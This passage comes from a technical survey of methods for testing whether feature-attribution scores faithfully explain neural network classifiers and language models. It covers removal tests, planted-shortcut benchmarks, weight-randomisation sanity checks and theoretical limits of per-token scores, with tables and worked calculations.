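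ROAD, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues published in 2022, avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline of the mask hard to detect. But the filling can restore part of what the test was meant to remove. Text also has no equivalent, because the average of two neighbouring words isn't a word. A more general approach, which Sarpong and Commey call the conditional value function, fills in the missing features in many realistic ways that fit the remaining ones, and averages the model's output over the results. These inputs look natural, but the method requires an estimate of how the missing features depend on the rest. It can also credit a word that the model ignores, if that word helps to predict another word that the model uses.

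Madsen and colleagues instead prepare the model for the test. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half at rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of performance on unmasked text, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic datasets. They also ran a statistical check on the model's internal vectors, which can reject the hypothesis that masked inputs are compatible with the training data but cannot prove it. The check consistently did not reject the hypothesis only after this kind of fine-tuning.

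They then masked the top tenth of the tokens, recalculated the scores, masked another tenth, and so on. They expressed the area between the resulting curve and the random-masking curve as a percentage of what an ideal method would achieve by going straight to fully masked performance. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller RoBERTa gave these results:

- leave-one-out: 171%
- signed integrated gradients: 106%
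- plain gradient magnitude: 40%
- signed gradient times input: −12%, which is worse than random

Results above 100% are possible because signed scores can steer the model into the wrong class, which lowers accuracy further than masking everything.

Leave-one-out does well partly because it uses the same masks that the model trained on and the test applies. More importantly, the results come from a model trained in this special way, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary model that is already deployed. The procedure also doesn't transfer directly to decoder-only models, which have no mask token.

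### Concentration, step size and output range

Even with familiar masks, the first few removals would determine most of a deletion score. In f₂, placing x₃ first and the other three features in the worst order gives an average drop of 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.90. Placing x₃ last and the other three in the correct order gives 0.45. A map can therefore score well by identifying one decisive region, even if it ranks everything else badly.

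*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports this trade-off for image maps. Sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion, where secondary details help to build up a recognisable picture from black. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real image and initially stays close to it. That is fair for the early steps, but the area under the curve also includes the late ones, when almost nothing is left. Reporting both tests makes the bias easier to see, though there may then be no method that is best overall.

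The score also depends on how many features we remove at each step. If we remove the features of f₁ two at a time, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and the average drop becomes 0.85 instead of 0.75. Swapping x₂ and x₄ in the ranking would no longer change the result. The choice of stand-in also affects the score. Edin and colleagues had to use the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has no mask token, so differences between its scores and BERT's may partly reflect the different kinds of removal. On images, Petsiuk and colleagues found that starting from a blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of every method.

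The range of possible scores differs from model to model. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) cautioned against comparing models with faithfulness scores based on repeated masking. Edin and colleagues later searched all removal orders on short Yelp reviews and found that the best achievable AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and about 0.8 for a BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models.

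Their normalised AOPC rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The number of possible orders grows as n!, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about Bn² runs, compared with n for the ordinary score. With a beam of 5, a 512-token text took around 10 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles, needed a beam of 1,000, possibly because the output changed only when groups of words were removed together.

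In tests of twelve models and eight attribution methods on five datasets, normalisation changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. For sufficiency on long Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between results before and after normalisation was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ranking of methods changed slightly and the ranking of models did not change.

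Raw scores are probably enough for choosing an attribution method for one model. Comparing models requires normalising the scores, and a normalised score of 1 means only that no order scores higher on this test.

### Soft masks and unequal averages

Zhao and Shan proposed softer tests in 2024. Their method treats each token's score sᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each token's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes the embedding with probability sᵢ. It then measures how far the model's distribution over the next token has moved, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If d₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the two measures are

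Soft-NS = max(0, d₀ − d_keep) / d₀

Soft-NC = d_remove / d₀

A higher result is better on both tests. They use the size of each attribution score as well as its rank, and they don't need a cut-off between kept and removed tokens.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), Xin Huang and Antoni Chan found that Soft-NS is seriously flawed because methods with higher average scores keep more of the input. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089, and attention kept 17 and got 0.052. Random scores did better than all six established methods in that comparison, and only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random, with 62 words kept and a Soft-NS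 of 0.138.

Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of tokens, π. It raises each score to a power α, chosen so that

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 1.4 of the 4 tokens on average. With α = 1/2, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which keep 2.2 of the 4 tokens, so π = 0.55. The ranking stays the same. The corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, use the adjusted scores. Huang and Chan calculate both measures for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws for each value, and report the area under the curve.

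They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. Grad-ELLM applies its attention and gradient weights to each token's value vector and adds up the result. Of the methods not yet described here, DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's value vector to zero. The averages over the five tasks were:

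| Method | Llama π-Soft-NS | Llama π-Soft-NC | Mistral π-Soft-NS | Mistral π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
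| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

Random scores now come last on π-Soft-NS for both models, as they should. On π-Soft-NC, they still beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on Llama, and both simpler gradient methods on Mistral. In Huang and Chan's example curves, real methods beat random scores only when π is above about one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the model needs that much context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

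Grad-ELLM's first place on π-Soft-NC depends on one task, BoolQ. Soft-NC can exceed 1, and BoolQ dominates the average with values of up to 2.4 on Llama. Over the other four tasks, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each model and dataset, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. The correction for unequal averages still seems well founded, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a zeroed embedding is unlike anything in normal text.

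Masking a token also changes where the model attends. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version of the test that kept the attention weights from the original text. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama had depended on letting attention change after masking. With the weights fixed, its average π-Soft-NC fell below that of every method except ReAGent and random scores.

### The same output by a different route

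A model can also return to its original answer through a different internal computation. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To see how much rerouting can occur, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which searches directly for maps with high insertion scores. For each image, EQO optimises five nested soft masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, then averages them into one map.

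To check the route, they look at the channels in the last block of features before the classifier. Starting from the unmasked image, they switch off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss hurts the prediction most, until the class probability falls below half its original value. They then repeat the insertion test with those channels off. The ratio

ρ = insertion area with the channels off / normal insertion area

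is the share of the score that survives without the features behind the original prediction. A high ρ suggests that the masked images reach the answer another way. As a control, switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, with ρ around 0.995.

A second check starts from an entirely black image and tests whether the optimisation can still make the network predict a requested class. The mask is then the only possible source of evidence, much as in the balloon example. Zhang and McMillan ran the insertion, deletion and ρ tests on 3,000 ImageNet pictures with two convolutional networks. Each cell gives VGG16 first and ResNet50 second:

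| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Class produced from black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.102 / 0.139 | 0.388 / 0.433 | not run |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 0.357 / 0.382 | not run |
| EQO | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 0.793 / 0.822 | 94.7% / 97.1% |
| EQO with strict filter | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 0.360 / 0.422 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
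| EQO with looser filter | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.081 / 0.093 | 0.423 / 0.458 | 0.1% / 0.1% |

EQO has by far the best insertion scores, but about 80% of each score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. Its maps are scattered fragments. Its deletion scores are the worst in the comparison, so running both standard tests would already have raised suspicion here.

The filters in the last two rows come from ClipGrad, Zhang and McMillan's remedy. During optimisation, the strict version blocks any update that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The looser version blocks only updates that would switch on units that were inactive on that image. Both bring ρ back into the range of ordinary methods and still give higher insertion scores than Grad-CAM or RISE. But ρ alone isn't enough, because a third variant had an unremarkable ρ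 of 0.424 on VGG16 and still produced the requested class from black in 95.2% of cases.

Zhang and McMillan also compare activations directly, and write that EQO's activations match the originals less well than the other methods' do. This is true by squared error, but by cosine similarity integrated gradients was even further from the originals on both networks. Integrated gradients also had very low insertion scores, so its masked images seldom recovered the prediction. A large change in activations is therefore evidence of rerouting only when the insertion score is also high.

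On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, EQO reached an insertion score of 0.844, compared with 0.518 for AttnLRP and 0.489 for LeGrad. It produced the requested class from a black image in 99.5% of cases. With the strict filter, this fell to 0.1% and the insertion score was 0.609. The ρ test, which here masks image patches instead of channels, worked less well, with EQO scoring 0.453 and AttnLRP 0.467. For transformers, the evidence of rerouting therefore comes mainly from the black images and the changed activations.

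EQO is an extreme case, built to maximise the score. On the two convolutional networks, the ordinary methods listed had ρ values between about 0.36 and 0.46, so the experiments don't show that their insertion scores come mostly from rerouting. The risk is greater for methods that search for the masks or removal orders that score best, as one of Madsen and colleagues' methods does with beam search. The upper limit in normalised AOPC comes from the same kind of search, so it could also reflect orders that exploit the model's response to strange inputs. Zhang and McMillan studied only single-label image classification, and they set no threshold for ρ above which an attribution counts as unfaithful.

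## What do tests with a known answer show?

Removal tests evaluate an attribution by how the model responds to damaged inputs. Some researchers instead set up the training data, the network or the images so that they know beforehand which features the output depends on. They can then check whether a method scores those features highest.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text classifiers. A shortcut is a simple rule that a model learns from its training data but that fails on slightly different data. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original texts, inserted them into randomly chosen examples and set the label by one of three rules:

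- **Single token**: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context**: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair**: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The added examples made each training set 20% larger. For the second and third rules, the team also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that no token was informative on its own.

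To check that the models had learned the rules, they built test sets in which every example contained the shortcut. The BERT models trained with shortcuts got at least 99.7% of these examples right, while those trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. So the planted tokens must drive the predictions, though ordinary words may still have a small influence. The attribution results were very similar on examples in which the shortcut reversed the original label.

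They then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. If a rule uses two tokens, only the top two places count. The table gives the average and range over nine tests, which pair each of the three rules with two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

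| Method | BERT average | BERT range | LSTM average | LSTM range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 masked copies | 0.83 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from a mask or unknown-word token | 0.65 | 0.47–0.99 | 0.84 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.82 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Signed average of the gradient's coordinates | 0.42 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20–0.60 |

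All of these methods beat chance. The shorter film reviews average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put a single planted token first about 5% of the time. But in BERT, gradient times input failed to rank that token first in 71% of those reviews. The length of the gradient vector ranked it first in 99%, though it has no sign and so can't show whether a token raises or lowers the model's output.

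The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on where its path started. On the longer film reviews with a single planted token, precision was 0.99 when the path started from BERT's mask token and 0.28 from the padding token. When the path started from a zero vector, the method did exactly as badly as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests. Layer normalisation may be part of the reason. BERT applies it to each embedding before the first layer, which largely cancels the effect of stretching an embedding, the effect that gradient times input measures. Bastings and colleagues suggest instead that the gradient succeeds on BERT because the connections carrying vectors past each layer make the model's gradients less noisy.

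A method that found an easy shortcut could still miss a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts, but its precision on the token-in-context shortcut fell to 0.35 in the longer reviews. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable. Even a method with a perfect score on the ordered pair would only show a developer which two tokens matter, not that their order matters.

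### Images with disconnected regions

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, control the network instead of the training data. In their DiFull test, they arrange four pictures in a two-by-two grid, process each picture separately and give each its own classifier. The score for the top-left picture cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong.

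They measure the result as

L = positive attribution inside the target picture / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect method gets 1, and one that spreads its scores evenly gets 1/4. The bottom-right picture shows the same class as the top-left one, so the test exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the model used it.

Gradient methods were almost perfect on this test, but that result is unimpressive because the gradient for a disconnected picture is always zero. Covering small regions one at a time also worked well. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their averaged gradients, highlighted both pictures of the same class even though only one could affect the score. RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks, did poorly because irrelevant pixels got credit whenever they shared a mask with relevant ones.

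The test can't show whether the scores within the target picture are right. Rao and colleagues also ran it only on two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. To adapt the test to a vision transformer, one could run the model on each picture separately. Giving each picture its own classifier on top of a shared transformer wouldn't be enough, because attention can mix patches from all four pictures in the first layer.

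Tests on the two networks also showed that Grad-CAM usually has an unfair advantage over gradient methods. Researchers tend to apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it has to explain only the final part of the computation, but apply gradient methods to the whole network. When Rao and colleagues let the other pictures influence the output and applied every method to the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the target picture about as well as Grad-CAM.

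A more common test checks whether the highest score falls inside an object's outline. Like LeGrad's overlap scores, this measures only plausibility, and the result also depends on how coarse the map is. LIME and KernelSHAP often score whole regions of an image, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest score. The usual rule counts a hit if any of them lies inside the outline, which gives these two methods an advantage. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead draws one of the tied pixels at random, which removes most of that advantage. When the paper averages every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, AttnLRP and another version of LRP do best on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

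### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures for *FunnyBirds*, showing 50 invented bird species that each have their own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are computer-generated, the team can render the same scene without the beak and measure how much the classifier's score for the species falls.

To make such pictures familiar to the classifier, they randomly removed up to five parts from each bird in half of the training set. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so they trained the classifier to treat all matching species as equally valid. This avoids the grey patches and other strange inputs of ordinary deletion tests.

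They added up each method's scores within each part, ranked the parts by these totals, and compared that ranking with the ranking by the measured effect of removing each part. They published the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. The first column below converts them to average rank correlations, where 0 means no correlation. Some sets of parts are enough to identify the species, and the second column shows how much of such a set each method highlighted. The third shows how often each method picked out the right parts when explaining two different species. Guessing gives 0.5. All results are for ViT-B/16.

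| Method | Ranking of parts | Sufficient parts found | Right parts for each species |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.52 | 0.86 | not possible |
| Chefer and colleagues' first method | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| LIME | not scored | 0.95 | not scored |

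Most methods were better at finding relevant parts than at ranking them. RISE ranked the parts best but was among the weakest at finding a sufficient set. Gradient times input had almost no success at ranking, as in the BERT tests. The order of the top three is uncertain because retraining the transformer changed integrated gradients' ranking correlation by about 0.06, which is as large as the gap between RISE and rollout.

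The removal effects are also a less certain ground truth than a planted token. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that, by removing one part at a time, they assume the model treats parts independently. The 50 species use only a small fraction of the 2,592 possible combinations, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Removing one of two redundant parts may then change little, as with redundant words in a review. Weak correlations may therefore mean that a method has failed or that a ranking of separate parts describes the model badly, and Hesse and colleagues consider both explanations.

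### From artificial to natural inputs

It is unclear how well success on these tests carries over to ordinary inputs. A planted token is a rare, unambiguous signal that determines the label by itself or with one other token. An ordinary review may contain a dozen overlapping signs of approval, none of them decisive, and a method that finds planted tokens could still divide credit badly among these signs.

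But planted tokens do have real counterparts. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT learned to ignore most of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but their results barely changed because the models learned to ignore these distractions. This suggests that simple graphics aren't the main problem, but the experiment doesn't test the messier evidence in natural images.

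The ranking of methods also changed from one model to another. The gradient's length was best on BERT but mediocre on the LSTM, and RISE's correlation with the part rankings was 0.58 on ViT-B/16 but only 0.12 on the convolutional network ResNet-50. A planted test is therefore most useful when it uses the kind of model and shortcut that a developer expects to investigate. A method that misses an obvious planted shortcut is a poor choice for finding subtler ones in that model. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a method is a good choice, and Hesse and colleagues recommend also testing on natural images.

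### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic check. They replace a model's trained weights with random ones, cumulatively by layer from the output down to the input, and recompute the saliency map. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. In a second check, they retrain the model on shuffled labels.

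The tests used three kinds of image classifier, none of them a transformer. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

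The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition. It isn't sufficient, since a method that returned fresh random numbers every time would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overlooks this when it applies the check to its own vision transformer. The maps before and after randomisation had little in common, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

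Even this modest conclusion depends on how we measure similarity. Suppose randomisation changes scores of 3, −2 and 1 to −3, 2 and −1. The maps are identical if we ignore the signs and exact opposites if we keep them. Adebayo and colleagues found a less extreme version with integrated gradients. When they compared absolute values, the maps remained similar after randomisation, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, which helps preserve the picture's outline. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this step for images, the method was sensitive to randomisation.

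Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a common similarity measure, SSIM, rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which brings the whole factor close to zero. A noisy method therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights even if its maps are uninformative.

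The order of randomisation matters too. Randomising from the top down keeps the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. We should therefore expect some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. Connections that skip layers preserve even more of the network's original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. Transformers also carry vectors forward past each layer, so the same concern probably applies to them.

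This helps explain why Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation check but clearly better when Binder and colleagues covered regions of the image and measured the effect. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the randomisation check, so failing the original check may partly reflect the task.

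*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs. One averages each map over several slightly altered inputs to reduce noise. The other randomises the whole model at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it requires no layer order or similarity measure. The critics accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

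### Steering features inside a model

We can also intervene inside a model and compare the effects with attribution scores. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers also call these directions features, but they are not tokens or patches. Adding more of one direction to the vector, known as steering, may change what the model writes.

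In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) steered 116 such features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They gave it sentences from film reviews and measured how much steering each feature changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The size of the change shows the feature's importance, and the sign shows the direction of its effect.

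The attribution scores came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a review's sentiment from the internal features. For a linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give the same scores. These scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured importance and −0.05 with direction. For a small neural-network probe, SHAP's correlations were 0.28 with importance and −0.16 with direction. Neither correlation with direction differed significantly from zero. The correlations with importance are fairly weak, though Xie and Al-Moubayed call them moderate. The linear probe's own weights had a much higher correlation with direction, at 0.41.

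The failure on direction may be due largely to averaging. For the linear probe, the average score of feature j is

Φⱼ = wⱼ × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. The two groups are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly a matter of chance. Multiplying by it scrambles the useful sign of wⱼ. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem and did better on direction, but their correlation with the effect of removing active features was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

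A probe may also rely on different features from those GPT-2 uses to choose its next word. The scores could then be faithful to the probe and still fail to predict the effects of steering. The experiment therefore tests a common way to interpret internal features more than it tests SHAP itself. It also shows that agreement between methods can be misleading. On the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the steering effects.

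Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a known-answer test with 100 pairs of sentences. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They measured how often a feature changed by the edit ranked above an unchanged one, where 50% is chance. SHAP scored 79% for additions but only 52% for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

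## When does one score per token or patch fail?

Tests with a known answer mostly check whether a method finds the right tokens or patches. They don't show whether any list of one score per token or patch could describe the model accurately. No pair of word scores could do so in the invented "never fails" example. Three theoretical papers address more general limits, but each covers a narrower case than it first appears to.

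### Features that multiply

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, compare scores with the model's behaviour on every possible subset of features. If αᵢ is the score of feature i, N is the set of all n features and ∅ is the empty set, the errors for a subset S are

insertion error = |v(S) − v(∅) − Σ αᵢ|

deletion error = |v(N) − v(N without S) − Σ αᵢ|

where both sums run over the features in S, and an absent feature has the value 0. They add up each error over all 2ⁿ subsets. The insertion and deletion tests described earlier follow a single order and use only the ranking, whereas these errors also depend on the size of the scores.

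Their main example splits the features into three equal blocks, A, B and C. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the function is

p = (product of all features in A and B) + (product of all features in B and C)

With one feature per block, this is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, which equals 2 when all three features are present. You et al. prove that the total insertion error of any per-feature scores has a lower limit. They computed this limit for up to 20 features by solving a linear optimisation problem, and found that it grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They conjecture that this growth continues, although an earlier DebugML blog post on the project states it as a theorem.

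A hand calculation that isn't in the paper shows why some error is unavoidable. If single scores described the function exactly, then for any two features

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither) = 0

whatever other features stay in place. For x₁ and x₂ without x₃, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the errors on those four subsets add up to at least 1. With x₃ present, it is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 again. The total error is therefore at least 2, which scores of 0, 1 and 0 achieve. In larger versions, the same comparison works once for each of the 2^(n/3) subsets of block C, so the total must be at least 2^(n/3). The exponential growth is real.

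But the number of subsets grows faster still, so the average error can shrink while the total grows. Suppose every feature gets a score of zero. The error on each subset is then simply the output, which is 0 unless the subset contains all of A and B or all of B and C. The total is 2 · 2^(n/3). With nine features, that is 16 over 512 subsets, an average of about 0.03. With 30 features, it is 2,048 over more than a billion subsets. (The curve that You and colleagues fitted to their results gives a minimum of about 27 for nine features, which can't be right if all-zero scores achieve 16.)

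All-zero scores obviously explain nothing, and they miss the full input's value of 2 entirely. Shapley values get that value right by giving 1/3 to each feature in B and 1/6 to each of the others. The table compares the two, again by hand calculation, with a version that scores groups:

| Scores for nine features | Prediction for the full input (actual value 2) | Total insertion error | Average error |
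|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0 | 16 | 0.03 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 496 | 0.97 |
| A with B, and B with C, scored 1 each | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values have 31 times the total insertion error of no explanation, but this is mostly a fault of the measure. It counts every subset as much as the full input, and nearly all subsets output 0 because they leave out at least one feature that each product needs.

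Deletion errors have a similar problem. Take the product of 20 features, all equal to 1. Removing any number of them reduces the output from 1 to 0. No set of individual scores can match this for every removal. The best scores are 0.1 each, which give a total error of about 185,000 over all possible removals, or 0.18 on average. These scores predict a loss of 0.1 when one feature is removed and 2 when all of them are, but the actual loss is 1 in both cases. They are accurate only when about half the features are missing, as in most random masks.

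Group scores avoid these errors because a group's score counts only while all its members are present. Inserting the last missing member adds the whole score, and deleting any member removes it. You et al. prove that if a polynomial's terms use m different sets of features, m groups are enough to make both insertion and deletion error zero. Each set becomes a group, scored by the total value of the terms that use exactly those features, and groups may overlap. The proof works because setting a feature to zero removes every term that contains it and leaves the other terms unchanged.

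The theorem guarantees a short explanation only if the polynomial has few terms. The "never fails" values, for example, equal −x₁ − x₂ + 3x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ stand for the two words. An exact explanation therefore needs three scores for two words (−1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and +3 for the pair). A single score of +1 for the phrase leaves a total insertion error of 2, compared with at least 3 for separate word scores. A polynomial of this kind can represent any value function over n features, but it may need up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so the exact list of groups for a complicated model could be far longer than the text.

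Single scores fail because models multiply features together. You et al. blame correlated features, but a linear model has exact single scores however strongly its inputs are correlated, and x₁x₂ has none even if its inputs are independent. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right groups, and You et al. instead train a model that chooses its own groups.

### Attention as an average

Nobody knows in advance whether a trained transformer behaves like one of these polynomials. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, start from the architecture instead. They consider additive models, which give each token a weight and add the weights up:

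F = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

In such a model, a review consisting of "perfect perfect" gets the weight of "perfect" twice. Leemann and colleagues prove that a simple transformer without position information can't reproduce this. Suppose the input is one token repeated k times:

1. Every copy has the same embedding and therefore the same value vector.
2. The copies are indistinguishable, so the softmax gives each an attention weight of 1/k.
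3. The attention output is the sum of k identical vectors, each multiplied by 1/k, which is the same vector for every k.
4. The position that makes the prediction also carries forward the same embedding for every k, so the rest of the network receives the same input and produces the same output.

The additive model's output is b + kw, which changes with k unless w is zero. The vectors are still identical after the first layer, so the same argument applies to every later layer. It also holds for models with several attention heads, for GPT-style models that attend only to earlier tokens, and for additive weights that depend on position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

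Real transformers do encode position, so they could in principle count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size couldn't undo the averaging for every possible text. This is a plausibility argument and not part of the proof, but their experiments with unmodified models support it. They measured log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive. One BERT classifier gave these outputs:

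| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 |

The first two rows imply that "perfect" adds nothing when it comes second. An additive model must then predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone.

Their alternative, SLALOM, is a surrogate that gives each token two scores. The value u is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines its share of the total when other tokens are present:

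F = Σ aᵢuᵢ, where aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

SLALOM predicts −0.05 for the pair "perfect" and "worst" when their values are 2.5 and −2.6 and they have equal importance. If the factor e^s were three times as large for "worst", the prediction would be about −1.3. In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

If a model follows SLALOM exactly, 2m − 1 runs are in theory enough to calculate all its scores, where m is the number of different tokens. Runs on single tokens give the values, and runs on pairs give the importances. But this calculation is numerically unstable in practice, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of model outputs. Their faster version uses random two-token texts. The more accurate one, SLALOM-fidel, uses copies of the original text with up to five tokens deleted.

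To test it, they removed up to ten random tokens from texts and used each method's scores to predict the change in the output of sentiment classifiers. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, AttnLRP. This is good evidence that the classifiers' behaviour was not additive, but the comparison favours SLALOM-fidel because it was designed for small deletions like these and has two numbers per token. A fairer comparison would use a method with one score per token and an equal number of scores for phrases.

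SLALOM-fidel's advantage disappeared when only the ranking of tokens mattered. Leemann and colleagues combined its two scores into one and compared methods on film reviews, using a test that changes the input in order of score. SLALOM-fidel and SHAP both averaged 0.032 over three models (lower is better), compared with 0.041 for AttnLRP. Additive scores can therefore rank tokens usefully even when they predict the size of changes less well.

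### Masking at a fixed length

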